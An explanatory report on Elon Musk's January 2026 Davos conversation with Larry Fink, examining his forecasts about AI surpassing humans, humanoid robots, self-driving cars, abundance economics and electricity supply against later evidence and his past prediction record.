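# Elon Musk's conversation with Larry Fink at Davos, January 2026: AI, robots and abundance

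## How did Musk come to speak at Davos, and how was it reported?

On 22 January 2026 Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke for about half an hour at the World Economic Forum's Annual Meeting in Davos, Switzerland. It was his first appearance there. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, interviewed him. Musk said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and smarter than all of humanity together by 2030 or 2031. He said humanoid robots, which have a roughly human body and are meant to work in places made for people, would come to outnumber people. He described AI and robots together as the path to "abundance for all", meaning goods and services so plentiful that everyone lives very well. He also said AI and robots needed great care.

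The World Economic Forum is a non-profit body based in Geneva that brings political and business leaders together each January. The 2026 meeting, its 56th, ran from 19 to 23 January. In its press release *A Spirit of Dialogue Brings Record Numbers of World Leaders to Davos* (2026), the Forum said it expected close to 3,000 participants from over 130 countries and promised them "an impartial platform".

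Fink, who interviewed Musk, runs BlackRock, the world's largest money manager. He was also Musk's host, as the Forum's interim co-chair, having stepped in after its longtime chair, Klaus Schwab, left under scrutiny. His reputation was at stake that week, and according to Semafor's *How Larry Fink (and Donald Trump) saved Davos* (2026), he cajoled chief executives onto the main stage and personally asked President Trump to come.

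Musk spoke for three companies. Tesla makes electric cars and is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. SpaceX launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and had merged in March 2025 with X, Musk's social network. Musk led all three, and they were financially linked. According to Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amendment to its annual report, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI's parent company six days before the talk, and SpaceX bought that parent eleven days after it. Musk's argument on stage for putting AI data centres in orbit was also an argument for combining SpaceX and xAI.

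### Musk and the Forum before 2026

Musk had spent years making fun of the meeting. In 2022 he asked on X whether its organisers were "trying to be the boss of Earth", a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk, Davos’ Most High-Profile Hater, to Make First Appearance* (2026). That December, according to Business Insider (2023), he wrote that the Forum had invited him and he had declined. A week later he added that he had not suspected the organisers of "diabolical scheming"; the meeting just "sounded boring af lol". AP's *Davos organizers* (2023) dates this second post to 22 December, and PolitiFact dates it to 30 December. Since the two posts came a week apart, AP may have given the second post the date of the first. In January 2023, by PolitiFact's dating, he called the Forum an "unelected world government that the people never asked for and don't want". The word "elitist", which appears in most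 accounts of the feud, seems to be a reporter's summary. Sriram and Shah (2026), in *Musk to attend Davos for first time after years of criticizing WEF*, used it without quotation marks to sum up his complaints.

The Forum disputed the story about the invitation. Its spokesman Yann Zopf told AP in January 2023 that it had invited Musk a few times in the 2010s, most recently in 2015, and that he had never registered. Musk did not reply to AP's request for comment. He may have meant an old invitation, though the timing of his posts suggested the 2023 meeting.

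Relations between Musk and the Forum improved in 2025. Bloomberg reported that the organisers invited both Musk and the newly elected Trump that year, and that the Forum called Musk "welcome" because of interest in "his new role" in the administration, but he did not attend. A year later, Bloomberg described him as a last-minute addition. A Reuters preview by Sriram and Shah, published on the day of the talk, reported that the latest programme listed him at 1530 GMT, or 4:30 pm in Davos. He flew in from California. Twenty minutes before going on, he asked his followers on X what he should say, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk makes surprise Davos appearance in striking reversal*. Fink called Musk "a great friend" on stage, and it is a reasonable guess, though only a guess, that he had invited him in person, as he had invited Trump.

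### The half hour, in order

The transcription company Rev published a timestamped transcript, *Musk Speaks at WEF* (2026). Fink began by telling the audience, "That was not a large applause. Start again." He asked how many quotable lines to expect, and Musk guessed five.

Musk made his first joke within a minute. He said he had heard about the formation of a "peace summit" and wondered whether that was "piece", as in a little piece of Greenland and a little piece of Venezuela. "We got one," said Fink. The US government had just held an event in the same building for its new Board of Peace, with Gaza as a main subject, according to the Forum's live blog, *Live from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Chhabria and colleagues, 2026). Trump had argued the day before that the United States should control Greenland, and a few weeks earlier the United States had removed Venezuela's president by force.

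Fink then said that BlackRock's shareholders had earned a compound return of 21% since the company went public, and Tesla's 43%. He called this "another advertisement" for getting more citizens, especially Europeans, to invest, and asked the audience to imagine pension funds that had bought Tesla at the start. He presumably meant annual returns, in which case one dollar invested when Tesla went public in 2010 would have grown to roughly $260. The two figures are hard to compare because BlackRock went public in 1999 and has had to sustain its rate for a decade longer.

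Fink asked his first real question after three and a half minutes, about what Musk's projects had in common from an engineering standpoint. Musk said they were all very difficult, but instead of elaborating he described what the companies were for. He said SpaceX exists to carry life beyond Earth, because consciousness may be extremely rare, "a tiny candle in a vast darkness", and a disaster on one planet could put it out. On aliens, he said that SpaceX has 9,000 satellites up and has never had to steer one around an alien spaceship. He said Tesla's mission now included "sustainable abundance", which led him to discuss AI, robots and the need for caution with both. Fink asked whether the gains would be broad or narrow, and what would happen to human purpose.

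Ten minutes into the conversation, Fink asked whether the two of them could reverse their ageing. Musk said he had not spent much time on the subject but thought it "very solvable". He reasoned that nobody has an old left arm and a young right arm, so some clock must synchronise the body's 35 trillion cells, and that the cause of ageing will look obvious once somebody finds it. Matching arms are weak evidence for a clock, because both arms would also age alike if ageing were many separate kinds of damage that built up at about the same pace on each side. Musk added that death has some benefits, since a society of very long-lived people might ossify.

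The longest unbroken stretch of the conversation, about six minutes, was on electrical power and covered chips, China, solar panels and US tariffs. Musk then gave dates for Optimus, including sales to the public by the end of 2027, and for self-driving cars, which he called "essentially a solved problem". He expected Tesla's robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver) to be very widespread in the United States by the end of 2026. He also hoped that Tesla's supervised system, which drives while a human watches, ready to take over, would be approved in Europe within a month, and said "Yeah" when Fink asked if it would really happen that quickly.

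Fink asked how AI and automation were changing the economics of space, but Musk again changed the subject, this time to reusable rockets. SpaceX has landed the lower stage of its Falcon 9 rocket more than 500 times, but the upper stage, which costs about as much as a small to medium-sized jet, burns up on every flight. Musk hoped to show in 2026 that SpaceX could recover and reuse all of Starship, its much larger rocket, and said this would cut the cost of reaching space by a factor of 100, to under $100 a pound. He compared discarding a rocket to scrapping an airliner after each trip. He then argued that cheap launches would make space the cheapest place to run AI within "two years, maybe three". A solar panel in orbit is never affected by night, weather or the atmosphere, so by his figures it yields five times the energy of the same panel on the ground, and the computers could shed their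 heat through a radiator facing away from the sun.

The AI forecast, which supplied many of the headlines, came 27 minutes in and lasted about thirty seconds. Fink had asked about the next 10 or 20 years. Musk said he did not know what would happen in 10, but gave dates by which he expected AI to surpass any one human and then all humans together. Fink said "Wow" after the first date. After the second, he said that time was short and that he wanted to "humanize" his guest. The rest of the conversation covered science fiction, Star Trek, curiosity about the universe, and Mars, where Musk said he would like to die, "just not on impact". Musk closed by urging people to be optimistic.

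### BlackRock's stake in Tesla

Fink praised Tesla's returns without mentioning that BlackRock was one of its largest shareholders. Tesla's filing puts BlackRock third, behind Musk and the fund company Vanguard, with 188.8 million shares or 5.0%, but Tesla took that number from a notice that BlackRock filed in January 2024. Blarkad's *Tesla, Inc*, a page of data from the quarterly reports that big investment managers must file in the United States, lists BlackRock with 210 million shares at the end of 2025, worth $94.5 billion. That is about 5.6% of Tesla's 3.75 billion outstanding shares. Each 1% rise in Tesla's share price was therefore worth a little over $900 million to the holders of BlackRock's funds.

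The holding probably matters less to how one reads the interview than its size suggests, because the money is mostly clients' money and much of it sits in funds that track a share index and have to own Tesla whatever Fink thinks of Musk. He would have the same problem interviewing the head of almost any large listed American company. Still, a manager who holds 5.6% of a company, counts its boss as a friend and co-chairs the event is badly placed to cross-examine him, and Fink didn't try. Some of his questions were pointed, especially those about narrow gains and human purpose, and he later returned to the first of these. But he never asked why anyone should believe any of Musk's dates. Combs wrote in The National (*Elon Musk promises solar-powered satellites ... and casts doubt on aliens*) that Fink avoided anything that might have challenged his guest.

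### Two imperfect transcripts

The World Economic Forum's own transcript has errors, a few of which matter to anyone quoting the talk. It has Fink addressing Musk as "Neelan" and turns "abundance for all" into "a bund as a whole". It also drops the "don't" from Musk's "I don't think there's a more interesting time in history", which reverses the meaning. Rev's transcript includes the "don't", and Musk's words just before it ("we are in the most interesting time") show that Rev is right.

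Remarks attributed to the wrong speaker are harder to spot. In the Forum's version, Musk says that new electricity supply grows by "10 percent, 4 percent a year, max" and that China is building 100 gigawatts of nuclear power. (A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large reactor.) Rev attributes both remarks to Fink and has the first as "3%, 4%". The Forum's text often runs Fink's interjections into Musk's answers, so Rev is the safer guide to who said what.

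The Rev and Forum transcripts differ on who will build the robots that meet every human need. Rev has "the robots will actually make so many robots", while the Forum has "we" making them. Rev's version is a much stronger claim because it has machines building machines. *Elon Musk predicts robot-majority future in first Davos appearance* (Brezar, 2026), written for Euronews, also quotes the line with "we", so the weaker reading is probably correct. Rev's transcript also contains minor errors, such as "sun incidents" for "sun incidence".

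### The coverage

News reports emphasized different parts of the conversation. The Reuters report, as carried by BusinessWorld, led with Musk's criticism of US solar tariffs, a break with Trump, and his "aggressive targets" for Tesla. Axios' *Elon Musk* (2026) put robot sales by the end of 2027 in its headline. Brezar led with robots outnumbering people. In Fortune, Rogelberg's *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* (2026) opened with Musk's image of the candle in the darkness. She paired it with historian Rebecca Charbonneau's argument from a year earlier that technologists who see only limitless prosperity or collapse ahead will justify almost anything to avoid the collapse.

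Reports agreed more about the mood. The AFP report in eNCA's *Musk makes Davos debut with promise of robots for all* described a packed hall and a "remarkably subdued" conversation, in which Musk passed up the chance to attack the Forum and Fink did not press him on the Grok scandal over sexualised deepfakes. Brezar heard "limited laughter" at the Greenland joke. Quartz was the least impressed, calling the appearance a rerun with no new product, partnership or pledge, and comparing the dates Musk gave with similar ones from 2019 and 2020 that he had missed. That seems fair on the content. Quartz's guess that Musk came because the regulators and financiers he needs were in the audience is also plausible.

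Some reports got Musk wrong. NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026) reported that he said AI was already smarter than any individual human, when he had said it might be by the end of the year. Brezar wrote that Optimus would start on simple factory tasks by the end of 2026, but Musk had said that some of the robots were already doing them. The Forum's live blog summarised the talk without his warnings about AI and robots.

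The only prominent reaction from a named participant came from Fink, who agreed with Musk's optimism on stage. The closest to a second opinion came from a robotics panel that the live blog covered the same day, though its members were not replying to Musk. Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at MIT, said she could supply a robot that washes dishes or folds clothes, but it might cost half a million dollars. Jake Loosararian, who runs Gecko Robotics, thought fully autonomous robots were still a number of years away.

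Tesla's shares rose that day, though it is hard to separate the reasons. They were up 2% when Asianet Newsable reported on the talk. Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026) says they reached their session highs, up as much as 4%, after Musk posted that Tesla had begun robotaxi rides in Austin with no safety monitor in the car. They closed 4% higher at $449.36, their best day in two months, which Asianet Newsable attributed to the Austin news.

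## Will AI be smarter than any human by the end of 2026?

By December 2026 AI models had solved mathematical problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve, so in one sense they were already smarter than any human. Most listeners, though, would take Musk to mean that AI would match the best person at every mental task, which it still could not do. In September Musk did not expect that until 2027 or 2028.

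### What he forecast

Musk told Fink that AI "might" be "smarter than any human by the end of this year". In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he then adds, "I would say no later than next year". He said AI would become smarter than all of humanity together "probably by 2030 or 2031, call it five years from now".

The end of 2026 is therefore the less firm part of the forecast. Someone who gives an event a one-in-five chance can fairly say that it might happen, and isn't wrong if it doesn't. "No later than next year" is a firm commitment with a deadline of 31 December 2027.

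Some of the coverage lost these distinctions. Wired printed 2035 as the date for passing all of humanity, which contradicts Musk's "five years from now". The NDTV report that had Musk say AI was already ahead of any individual also changed his "probably" to "may" for the later date. Its readers would have thought him surer of the near date than of the far one, though his wording suggests the opposite.

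### What would count as smarter

Musk did not define "smarter". On the weakest reading, AI only has to beat every person at some hard tasks. IBM's Deep Blue did that in 1997 when it beat the world chess champion, so the claim is only interesting if general-purpose models do it on problems that seem to need broad intelligence. Good evidence would be a proof that others can check, answering a famous question that experts had worked on for years.

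AI solved several open problems in mathematics in 2026. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November the researcher Sophie Huiberts described AI solutions to what she called the two big open problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best plan under a set of limits. The Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers, was proved with AI the same month. On 4 December, according to GeekRadar, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. If "smarter than any human" means better than any human at some very hard things, the forecast came true before its deadline.

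People still had something to add, even in these fields. In October the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain basic computations can run, using a proof that an Anthropic model had produced and that they simplified and strengthened.

A much more demanding version of the claim is that AI at least equals the best person at every mental task. A single counterexample would disprove it. The claim would gain support if many people with money or reputation at stake looked for a task at which the best human still beats AI and found none.

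Programming is a likely counterexample. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept changes written by AI. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. The score doesn't compare the model with human programmers, but maintainers apply the same standard to each other's work, and good programmers presumably meet it more than half the time.

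In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, offered other counterexamples. He wrote that people can usually avoid making things up and that the best can write Pulitzer-worthy novels. The first point is weaker, since plenty of clever people make things up too. The second is harder to dismiss, though also harder to judge. Marcus was writing in early September, before that autumn's results, but those results did not include a novel.

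Musk's words could also mean that AI can replace experts at work. Showing that would take more than a test score. An engineering department or law firm would have to give AI whole jobs, including deciding what needs doing, and find that the work was sound without any expert checking it.

Some long projects in 2026 came fairly close. Anthropic reported that dozens of agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with one researcher in charge. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, used dozens of agents to do the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents took 24 days, under the direction of the company's staff.

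In both projects people had fixed the goal in advance, and the agents could use a proof checker to test whether each step was valid. Most expert work has no such checker. A maintainer deciding whether to accept a change has to consider whether anybody needs it, whether it fits the rest of the program and who will look after it later. The best model scored 49.1% on that kind of judgement. So the evidence suggests that AI can help one expert do what used to take a large team, which could cost many experts their jobs, but it does not yet show that AI can do the work without an expert.

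### The dates he gave before and after Davos

Musk had made a similar prediction before, with an earlier date. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted that Musk's previous forecasts had given later dates. The Irish Times (2024) reported that the prediction depended on supplies of electricity and hardware keeping up with demand. BusinessLIVE (2024) quoted a looser timeline from the same interview for AI smarter than the smartest human, "probably next year, within two years", a deadline that passed in April 2026.

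On Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots*, Musk said that by 2030 there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth. Fortune (2026) reported the forecast nine days before the Davos talk.

After Davos, Musk began to push back his dates. In June, he expected AI to write software as well as Stockfish plays chess by the end of 2026, according to Basenor's *Musk Predicts AI Will Hit Stockfish-Level Coding by End of 2026* (2026), a post on a shop's blog. Stockfish is a chess program that no human can beat. On 1 September, he told a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that this would happen "at some point next year", according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026).

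In summaries of that talk, Musk also gives AI 12 to 18 months. The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* (2026) applies this range to outstanding ability in programming, engineering design and other digital fields, and gives the end of 2027 for nearly all digital tasks. Musk was clearer in a post on X on 31 August, which Marcus reproduces. He wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year", meaning the end of 2027. That is close to the demanding version of "smarter than any human", but without the physical skills.

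Later in September, Musk pushed the date back. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, quotes him telling the AI researcher François Chollet that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest". Mehta describes a timeline that keeps shrinking, and it did shrink after 2017, when Musk expected AI to outperform people at everything around 2030 to 2040. Since April 2024, however, his predicted date has stayed roughly one to two years away.

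On 22 November, Musk apparently replied to someone on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," according to *Welcome to the Singularity*, a forum post (srmanuel, 2026). Taken literally, this would mean his Davos forecast came true more than five weeks before its deadline. He may have changed his mind because of the autumn's mathematics, but he gave no criterion for superintelligence. The same post also quotes him welcoming people to the singularity over a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software, though the word usually refers to AI improving itself so fast that nobody can foresee the result.

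### From one human to all of them

"Smarter than all of humanity collectively" could mean that AI would outperform everything people can do together through their universities, companies and markets, or only that it would do more thinking in total. Musk's 2024 version of the claim suggests the second meaning. He spoke of the "sentient compute" of AI exceeding that of all humans in five years, and said AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, perhaps tenfold every six to nine months.

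A rough calculation shows how much the timing depends on that rate. If the world's AI hardware could run the equivalent of only one human mind, its capacity would have to grow tenfold about 9.9 times to match eight billion people. That would take five years at one tenfold increase every six months, but more than seven years at one every nine months. Starting with a million such minds, a more realistic assumption, it would take 3.9 increases, or two to three years.

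In September 2026, however, Musk told the G20 that production of AI chips was rising by 40 to 50% a year. At 45%, a tenfold rise takes about six years, so 3.9 tenfold rises would take about 24 years. The two rates measure slightly different things, because newer chips do more work each and better software gets more out of every chip. But those improvements would have to be enormous to close the gap by 2031. Even a large total would not show that AI could outdo people working together, since a million copies of one model may share blind spots.

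### What other forecasters expected

Two heads of rival AI companies had given their own forecasts at Davos two days before Musk spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic largely stood by his earlier forecast that a model would work at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still saw about a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a machine can check the answers, whereas natural science requires experiments and someone to find the right question. The year's results largely fit this distinction.

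Amodei's date is near Musk's, but he says "many fields", so people could still do some things better. Hassabis's milestone requires AI to have every human ability, but not necessarily to surpass the best humans.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, polled a panel in April and May 2026 and got much later dates. It asked when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047.

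The panel's milestone sets a lower bar than Musk's, because the 90th percentile is well below the best person alive. But it is also broader, because it covers every such occupation, including the messy parts of each job. If Musk meant that AI would match the best person at every mental task by the end of 2027, he and the median expert are more than 20 years apart, because such an AI would presumably pass the panel's test at about the same time. If he meant only that AI would beat people at some hard problems, they don't disagree. The panel also answered before most of the year's mathematical results, and some members might now give earlier dates.

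### How often his dates hold

Greenberg and M., in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future*, tried to measure Musk's forecasting record for the website Clearer Thinking. They searched X and the news, and asked an AI research tool to look for predictions without favouring hits or misses. They kept predictions whose stated or implied deadline had passed, and left out trivial ones and ones Musk could easily make true himself. They judged that 7 of the 43 predictions left (16%) had come true on time.

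Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for the date with a 50% chance, so half his predictions should be late and half early. Greenberg and M. cite this in answer to the defence that his dates are marketing or a way to push his staff. Nowhere near half of his predictions came true on time, so they were poorly calibrated, meaning that his confidence did not match the results.

Luck is a poor explanation if the 43 predictions are treated as independent coin tosses. Of the $2^{43}$ (about 8.8 trillion) possible sequences of hits and misses, about 39.4 million contain seven hits or fewer, a probability of roughly 1 in 220,000.

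The predictions are not independent, however. Seventeen concern Tesla or cars and ten concern SpaceX, so one engineering problem can delay several of them. If the 43 carried only as much information as 12 independent predictions, the equivalent result would be two hits out of 12, and two or fewer would occur by chance about once in 52 tries. That still counts against Musk, but much less strongly than if all 43 were independent.

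The sample may also be skewed, because journalists might write more about his misses than his hits. But he would reach 50% only if the search had missed 29 correct predictions and no wrong ones. Greenberg and M. published a preliminary version and asked people to report omissions, and the resulting corrections made no meaningful difference. A moderate bias is plausible, but not one large enough to make him well calibrated.

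The harder problem is whether this record is relevant, because only one of the 43 predictions was about AI. That prediction failed, but a single case is almost no evidence. AI has also moved faster than many experts expected, unlike tunnels or cars. The record is a good reason not to treat Musk's confidence as evidence, but his AI dates have to be judged on evidence about AI.

### Self-driving as a shorter test

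His Davos claims about cars are closer to the subject, because self-driving uses AI for a task that ordinary people can do. He called it "essentially a solved problem" and said some insurers were offering half-price cover to customers who used Tesla's system. The discount suggests that accidents are fewer or cheaper when the software drives and a human watches, but it doesn't show that the software is safe without supervision.

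In the November post about Tesla's software, Musk celebrated a claimed 25-fold improvement in safety in version 15. If the claim is right, the software he had in January could still be made much safer, and "solved" described the general method at best.

He also expected robotaxis to be "very, very widespread" in the United States by the end of 2026. Tesla was only beginning rides without a safety monitor in Austin that day. He gave no number of cars or cities, so it will be hard to judge whether he was right. He was more exact in 2019, when, according to Quartz, he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". Greenberg and M. found that 2 of his 17 dated predictions about Tesla and cars had come true on time.

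The hope for European approval in February was a forecast about regulators as much as software. It concerned only the supervised system, so approval would mean that officials accept the software with a driver ready to take over, but could not confirm that the car no longer needs a driver.

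## Would cheap AI and robots bring abundance for everyone?

Billions of capable robots could make the world several times richer on average. But Musk's argument doesn't show that everyone would get a share, and by autumn 2026 Tesla's robots still could not do general work.

### The argument, with numbers

Musk argued that AI would become "essentially free or close to it" and that companies would build humanoid robots until the robots outnumbered people. He said economic output would equal the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots. With enough robots, he said, people would run out of things to ask for, and everyone would live very well. He limited this to "the benign scenario".

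His formula is $Y = p \times N$, where $Y$ is yearly output, $p$ is what the average robot produces in a year and $N$ is the number of robots. Suppose there are 10 billion robots, compared with 8.3 billion people, and each does as much in an hour as an average worker. The world's roughly 3.6 billion workers produce about $120 trillion a year, or $33,000 each. Robots can also work nights and weekends, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how quickly AI could change the world, estimates that a robot can work about five times as many hours as a 40-hour-a-week employee. Each robot would then produce about $167,000 a year, and all of them together nearly 14 times what the world produces now. Split equally, that would give every person about $200,000 a year, compared with $14,500 today.

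Musk later said that a billion robots would outproduce all of humanity within a decade (Phillips, 2026, *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*). On the same assumptions, a billion robots would do the work of five billion people, so his number is reasonable if the robots are as good as human workers.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula is true by definition, because average productivity is output divided by the number of robots. It predicts abundance only if average productivity doesn't fall as the number of robots grows. Adding robots to a factory that has run out of steel would not raise its output, so average productivity would fall. Shortages of electricity, ore, land or work that only people can do could have the same effect.

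A slightly better formula is $Y = 2/(1/L + 1/X)$, where $L$ is the amount of labour, including robots, and $X$ is everything that robots need but cannot supply. Both start at 1. In the example above, $L$ rises to about 14. If $X$ stays at 1, output rises to less than 1.9 times today's level, and each robot produces about 13% of what the simple formula predicts. With $X$ still at 1, adding more robots could never raise output above twice today's level.

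Economists call the two inputs complements in this case, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy where machines do a growing share of tasks. If capital and labour are complements, output in the model has a ceiling however much capital the economy builds. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the economist Pascual Restrepo's idea of bottleneck work and assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the economy does ever more of that task or when a little more of it becomes ever more valuable. People keep some of this physical work if computing power is limited and automating the work is expensive enough. With unlimited computing power, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any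 price.

But robots could dig the ore and build the power stations themselves, in which case $X$ grows too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the case for this, estimating that a robot could earn 200% of its cost in a year and so pay for itself in under six months. Investors would then invest heavily in robots, and the number of robots could double every few months. The ultimate limits on growth are also far away. By the paper's estimate, sunlight could supply 3.6 million GW, though collecting it with solar plants of today's design would take 20 billion tons of copper, or nearly 900 years of mining at the present rate.

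I would put most of the disagreement here: can robots produce nearly everything that robots need?

Even if cheap AI and robots could bring abundance, some wants would remain unmet. People want a house on a particular beach, or the best seats, and no number of robots can give those to everyone. This is an objection to Musk's claim that robots would satisfy every want, but not to the claim that everyone could have good food, housing and care.

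### How far Optimus has got

Musk told Fink that some Optimus robots were already doing simple factory tasks and would do more complex ones by the end of 2026. He said public sales would follow by the end of 2027, once the robots were safe, reliable and able to do almost anything an owner asked.

Two days earlier, Musk had been more cautious, warning in a post on X that early production of Optimus and the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel, would be "agonizingly slow" before becoming "insanely fast". He explained that almost every part and production step was new (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). This is compatible with what he told Fink, but at Davos he described only the fast phase.

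Musk also weakened his claim about factory tasks within days. On Tesla's next earnings call, he said Optimus was still in research and development, was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", and was there mostly to learn. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) goes slightly beyond his words, since he also said that Optimus had done some basic tasks. But the article is right about his earlier promises. In January 2025, Musk described a plan to build roughly 10,000 robots that year and said he was confident that several thousand would be doing useful things by the end of it.

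In September 2026 The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that production had risen roughly tenfold. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) puts output at a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August, with a goal of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla kept most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories worked under supervision in tightly controlled areas, on tasks Tesla had programmed them for. The robots could not generalize to other tasks, and their hands were fragile.

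Musk confirmed much of this on the October earnings call, which Lambert covered in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Early production had begun in Fremont, California, on a line designed for a million robots a year. Musk said Tesla still had to solve the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability, including keeping a robot from wearing out after a month. The hand was the main difficulty. Its fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and they can't heal as human skin does. Tesla planned to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy" to get training data.

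The argument for fast growth depends heavily on how durable robots are. A robot that takes nearly six months to pay for itself is a bad investment if it lasts one month, however many hours a day it works.

Optimus production at Fremont would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach its full rate, according to Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*. Tesla would start delivering robots to outside companies around the end of 2027, first for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock. Musk had given the same date at Davos, but for sales to the public. Yi (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, adds that Tesla disclosed no Optimus output, orders or revenue, and that nobody should expect large sales in 2027.

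At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said he expected "a very useful robot" to be in production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. He said Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), which notes that Tesla had neither opened orders nor announced a price. Phoenix Tech's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese summary of the meeting, reports that industrial customers would come first and homes would follow as output grew. Sales to the public by the end of 2027 therefore look unlikely, though a few token sales are possible.

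Even if Tesla meets its targets, it will be a long way from billions of robots. At a million a year, Fremont would take 10,000 years to build 10 billion. Yi reports an eventual target of 10 million a year for a second line in Texas, which would still take 1,000 years. Other companies will build robots too, and Lambert thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla. But numbers like Musk's probably require robots that build robots. According to CFi.CN's *马斯克称Optimus将贡献特斯拉80%收入 股价前景极度乐观* (2026), Musk described this in December as a "robot explosion", with teams of Optimus making more Optimus. But Optimus cannot yet do the general factory work this would require.

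### Is there enough electricity?

Musk said electrical power was the main limit on AI, and that "maybe even later this year" the world would produce more chips than it could turn on. A power shortage is hard to reconcile with AI that is almost free. The price of one answer can keep falling while total use grows, but if power is scarce, some people have to go without or pay more.

There was some evidence for the shortage. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that two large data centres in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty for years for lack of electricity. In September, though, IANS was still calling the power crunch "looming", so it is unclear whether chip production outgrew the power supply when Musk said it would. Comparing the growth rates of chips and electricity can also mislead, because AI uses only a small part of all electricity.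 If US supply grew by 4% a year, it would add about 20 GW annually, enough for 20 very large data centres if AI got all of it.

By December Musk was also worried about chips. He told shareholders that existing suppliers could not make enough for Optimus, and that Tesla would need its own factory, the Terafab.

### China's panels and the square in the desert

Musk cited China as the country without a power problem. He said it could make 1,500 GW of solar panels a year and was installing more than 1,000 GW a year. The manufacturing figure is plausible as factory capacity, but the installation figure is about three times too high. China's National Energy Administration reported roughly 315 GW of new solar in 2025 and about 1,200 GW in total at the end of that year. Musk may have mistaken the total for the yearly addition.

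The error also inflates his estimate of steady power. He divided by "four or five" to allow for night and cloud and got about 250 GW, half of average US use. Dividing 315 GW the same way gives 63 to 79 GW, or about an eighth to a sixth of US use. That is still a huge amount for one year, and his broader point about China stands. Rogelberg cites a finding by Global Energy Monitor, a research group, that China has nearly four times as much solar in operation as the United States.

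He also said that a square of solar 100 miles (160 km) on each side could power the whole United States. The country uses about 500 GW on average, and the square covers 25,600 square kilometres, so every square metre of land would have to yield

$$\frac{500 \times 10^{9}\ \text{W}}{25.6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{m}^2} \approx 20\ \text{W/m}^2$$

averaged over day and night. Real solar farms do worse, partly because they leave gaps between rows so that panels don't shade each other. Mark and Greta Bolinger of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2022 that large US solar farms yielded about 394 to 447 megawatt-hours per acre per year, which comes to 11 to 13 watts per square metre. The square would need sides of roughly 125 to 130 miles. Musk was too low by more than a third on area, but right that the US could do it with a very small part of its land.

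The bigger omission is storage. Musk mentioned batteries when he talked about China but not when he described the square. Supplying 500 GW through a 14-hour winter night would take 7,000 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and more to cover losses or a cloudy week.

Musk blamed tariffs when asked why the US wasn't building this. Rogelberg reports import taxes of up to 3,500% on solar equipment from four Southeast Asian countries. He also cites a 2025 working paper that found solar tariffs raised energy costs, slowed adoption and led to fewer installation jobs. The US imposed the new taxes after its trade commission found that imports were hurting American manufacturers. Musk wants Tesla to become one of those manufacturers, so the tariffs he criticised might protect his own factory.

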